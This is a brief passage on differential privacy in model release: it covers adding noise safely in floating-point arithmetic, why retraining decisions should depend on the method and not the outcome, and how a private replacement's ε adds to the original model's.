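The first three also need a safe way to draw and add the final noise in floating-point arithmetic. The decision to replace an unpublished model, like the decision to retry a failed solver, should depend on the method and not on how that run ended.

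Once a model is public, adding noise to later copies does not help, since anyone may have kept the original. A properly private replacement uses the same records again, so its ε adds to the first model's. The total therefore has no proven ε if the first model has none.
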